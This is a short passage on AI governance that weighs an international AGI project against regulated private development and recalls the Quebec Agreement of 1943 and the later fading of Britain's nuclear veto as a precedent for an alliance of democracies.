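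Several countries might instead hold an AI jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively argues that an international project would be better than private companies under regulation. Such a project might reduce racing and give governments a larger role in security. But it would also concentrate power, and more partners could make secrets harder to keep.

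Aschenbrenner suggests modeling an alliance of democracies on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which gave Britain and the United States a veto over each other's use of the bomb. Britain's veto did not last, and in December 1950 the joint statement after Truman's talks with the British prime minister said only that Truman wished to keep him informed.
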